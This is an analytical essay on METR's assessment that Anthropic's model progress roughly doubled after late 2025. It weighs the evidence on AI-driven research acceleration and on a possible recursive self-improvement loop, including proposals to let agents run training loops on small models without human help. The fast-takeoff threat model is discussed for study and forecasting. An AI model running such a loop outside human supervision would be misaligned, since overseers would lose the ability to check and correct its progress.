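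Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the rate was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Many people outside the company had expected less. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's earlier pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, asked forecasters about this kind of acceleration. It started from the premise that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held.

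### How METR measured the pace

METR relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress at the old pace per year.

The estimate depends on models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Anthropic's published documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. METR counted each model from the day most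 Anthropic employees could use it, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

The confidence interval covers only one way of analysing the data. Other choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which would mean two years of progress took about 17 months. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been better than its scores suggested, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Another possible explanation it gives for the lower figure is that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

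METR thinks Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, and the newest models already answer most of the questions on some benchmarks correctly. But the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, and some of the growth rates METR saw had risen further in recent months.

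The pace also nearly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that increase can be explained without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up that year, 40 per cent, in METR's time horizon. The new figure is therefore a reason to look for a feedback loop, but METR needed other evidence to decide whether AI had caused the latest speed-up.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

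METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and its help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share grew later.

It states with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This fits a December 2026 post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

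But ruling out training compute leaves other explanations. Anthropic could have hired more researchers, given them more compute for experiments or found an unusually good training method. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic made some of its gains by catching up with the leading companies, which is easier than leading.

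METR had data on many of these inputs, including staff numbers, and may well have had good reasons for the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic redacted them, so outsiders can't check.

### The evidence Anthropic kept back

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish a list of the topics, which include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR admits that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

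ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. Many of METR's conclusions match his own. He accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could show other companies how to go faster. The concern about other companies is a reasonable argument for withholding a description of a new training method, but is less convincing for a single number, such as how much research effort the latest gain required.

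Anthropic's behaviour in August suggests that it was not trying to look fast, even though it was about to sell shares to the public. Its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

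The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because a doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but find it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

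METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. These are not reasons to dismiss the result, but it would be much more trustworthy if a second team with the same data confirmed it.

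### Why employees' estimates count for little

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this is double the estimate they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and a twelvefold speedup for each employee doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company twelvefold.

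METR had learned to distrust such reports after running a randomised trial in 2025, which IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer with AI, although they had expected it to make them 24 per cent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

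The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all. It isn't evidence that AI slows down Anthropic's researchers, who have far better models than the developers in the trial had. Work that would have taken those developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it and felt as if it had taken about 80. They therefore overrated AI's help by a factor of only about 1.5, and dividing 12 by that factor still leaves 8.

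The stronger reason for doubt is that people can work much faster without producing proportionally more value. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but a much smaller gain in the value of their work. Someone who used to write one data analysis a day might now write ten and still need only two of them. Anthropic similarly concedes that its eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

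Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for a fourfold gain, Anthropic would have to value its AI tools as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without them, in meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely for Claude Mythos. A twelvefold gain is a much larger claim, though it concerns a later model.

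More formal surveys can also have problems. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised its staff survey for a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The rise from about six to 12 may be more informative than either number, since an employee who exaggerates by the same factor each time will still report the trend correctly. But that factor may change when employees have just received an exciting new model.

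### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra avoids relying on the polls by working backwards from the pace of the company to the productivity of its researchers. AI progress comes from training compute and from better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to account for the whole speed-up. Let $s$ be software's usual share of progress and $m$ the overall speed-up. Software progress must then go

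$$1 + \frac{m-1}{s}$$

times as fast. For overall progress to double, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast if $s$ is two-thirds, and three times as fast if it is one-half. Cotra arrives at the same range and then widens it to between two and three times, since AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

Software progress in turn depends on researchers and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, as in the substitution formula with $\rho$ at 0, researchers' productivity has to rise four to nine times, which is the square of the speed-up in software. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because several months of faster progress have already used up easy discoveries. It would be as if Anthropic's researchers had ten working days in every day.

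Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the polls' figure of 12. Squaring magnifies any error in the original measurement, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The following table uses METR's range of speed-ups and its guess of 80 per cent, and assumes that software accounts for half of ordinary progress.

| Measured speed-up | Part due to AI | Speed-up in software | Researchers' productivity |
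|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 6 times |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 4.04 | 16 times |

The polls are consistent with the table, but so is Kwa's much lower estimate of about 2.5 from Anthropic's code. If Kaplan is right that algorithms have dominated recent progress, the required productivity gain also falls. With software at nine-tenths of total progress, researchers in the third row would need to be 3.2 times as productive instead of six times.

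Cotra's more alarming claim is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. (The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier on the same evidence.)

The word "if" is important here because, by Cotra's own argument, Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to keep up with discoveries that are getting harder at twice the old rate. AI's help therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, and has to grow faster still for the acceleration to compound. Cotra regards continued growth in AI's help as a reasonable default, and it may be. But the returns premise requires that growth to outpace the rising difficulty, and a doubled pace in one year isn't enough to establish whether it will.

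### What agents can finish without help

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how well its agents do research. According to its November 2026 post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

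An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that takes three hours by hand, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the researcher spends about 2.8 hours on the task on average, which is only a small saving. At 46 per cent, the average is 2.1 hours, so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast. But the same success rate would save no time on a task where checking the answer took as long as finding it.

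Anthropic instead measures how much of the work its model directs. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. A straight line through the two published figures would reach 50 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent a year later. However, Claude presumably took on the easiest work first, and nobody knows how hard the last quarter will be to hand over.

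Naam, who estimated in September that the loop was several times too weak to sustain itself, argues in the November post that benchmarks make agents look far more capable of real research than they are. Extrapolations from capability indices give today's best models time horizons of many hours. On real work inside companies, Naam finds that models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

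Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while OpenAI's and Google's tasks are done by experts who know the code and might be as much as ten times faster. If they were ten times faster, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold. Naam concedes that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. With a doubling every four months, even a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months.

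But Naam also finds that the gap has been growing, which matters more because a fixed gap would only delay capable agents, whereas a growing one means that real ability improves more slowly than benchmark scores. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. One possible explanation is that researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, so a two-hour task in October may be harder than one in March. Another is that benchmark questions have clear answers and research questions often don't. OpenAI could test the first explanation by giving new models the tasks it assigned in the spring.

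OpenAI's figures also suggest that measured progress depends on the success rate required. Its agents have become twice as likely to finish tasks of two to four hours, but the tasks they can do reliably are still short. The higher success rate will help a company that can easily check results. Leaving agents alone for a month requires reliability on longer tasks, because a long project contains many short steps and a mistake in one can ruin the rest.

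Naam and Cotra therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic's progress could have doubled even though its agents still need frequent help. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic mostly by assisting people, and that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" in autonomous work. Naam and Cotra do disagree about what follows. Cotra expects AI's help to keep compounding, while Naam doubts that unreliable agents can take over the work that remains.

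### What the data mean for each premise

The evidence is strongest on the automation premise. AI led almost none of Anthropic's research at the start of 2026 and about a quarter by August. This figure and OpenAI's rising completion rates show that AI is taking over more of the work, but also that much of it remains. A fast takeoff requires automation to extend to the parts where agents now fail.

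The data provide almost no evidence about the returns parameter, $r$, because a surge of research speeds up discoveries at first whether $r$ is 2 or 0.5. METR saw no strongly diminishing returns and infers a significant risk of further acceleration. That is a fair description of the risk, but diminishing returns would probably take longer than a year to become obvious.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data. It found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though its understanding of them changed several times and it isn't confident in the conclusion. A fast takeoff requires more than continued progress, because a shortage of compute could allow progress at twice the old pace but prevent it from ever reaching ten times that pace.

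METR's central estimate is evidence against the most severe version of the compute bottleneck. With equal weights and a $\rho$ of −1, software progress can reach at most twice its old pace, but the table's third row requires a speed-up of 2.44. However, the row for 1.4 requires only 1.64, and more compute for experiments could have produced some of the gain. So the measurement makes a very low ceiling less likely but doesn't rule it out.

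Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Loop time would already be down to a month or two if each model had been the successor of the last, but the dates don't show whether researchers used one model to design the next. They also don't show how long each model took, because a company can train several at once.

None of the companies has yet observed AI's self-improvement loop running without people. Researchers still choose most of the problems, check the results and help agents that get stuck. If progress slowed sharply whenever researchers stepped away, the current acceleration would come from good tools making people more productive, which can continue for a long time without leading to an intelligence explosion.

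### Telling a lasting speed-up from a runaway

Another year of benchmark scores might not be enough to distinguish a constant speedup from a growing one. Suppose one company stays at 1.9 times the old pace of progress, while a rival starts there and becomes 20 per cent faster every quarter. The rival averages about 2.5 times the old pace over the year, which is within the interval METR already gives for Anthropic. Yet by the last quarter, the rival is progressing 1.7 times as fast as the first company.

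In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared several kinds of trend, including a hyperbolic one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, by how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. It found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures. The best fit on those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This looks more like a change of method than a feedback loop. Anthropic could repeat the test on its unreleased models. If the hyperbolic trend then predicted new results better than the two lines did, the case for runaway progress would be considerably stronger.

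Totals for the whole industry are harder to interpret, because they can accelerate when no company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of revenue. OpenAI's has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If OpenAI starts at 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and Anthropic starts at 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth has sped up. An industry-wide index of AI capability could mislead in the same way when the leader changes, so it is better to follow one company at a time.

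The most useful measurement would compare how much each new model raises research productivity with how much harder the next improvement has become. Suppose a model makes research 40 per cent more productive. If the next equal gain needs 30 per cent more work, it will take 93 per cent as long as the last one. If it needs 60 per cent more work, it will take 14 per cent longer. If these times kept shrinking over several models while the supply of chips and staff stayed fixed, that would be good evidence of a runaway. Companies already record much of the information needed, and METR saw some of it at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress.

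A company could also let agents run the whole loop on small models, with a fixed number of chips and no human help. The agents would try to improve the training method, and each improved model would become the researcher in the next round. If the gains faded after two or three rounds, that would be evidence of the kind of friction Chollet expected. If the gains kept growing, sceptics could still say that small models are easier to improve, and the next step would be to repeat the experiment on larger ones.

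Finally, as Ord suggests, companies could report how long each round of improvement takes, from the day their researchers get a model to the day they get the first successor that model helped design. METR already has the starting dates for Anthropic's models. If the interval fell to six weeks, an 11-week investigation like the evaluators' would be out of date before it ended.
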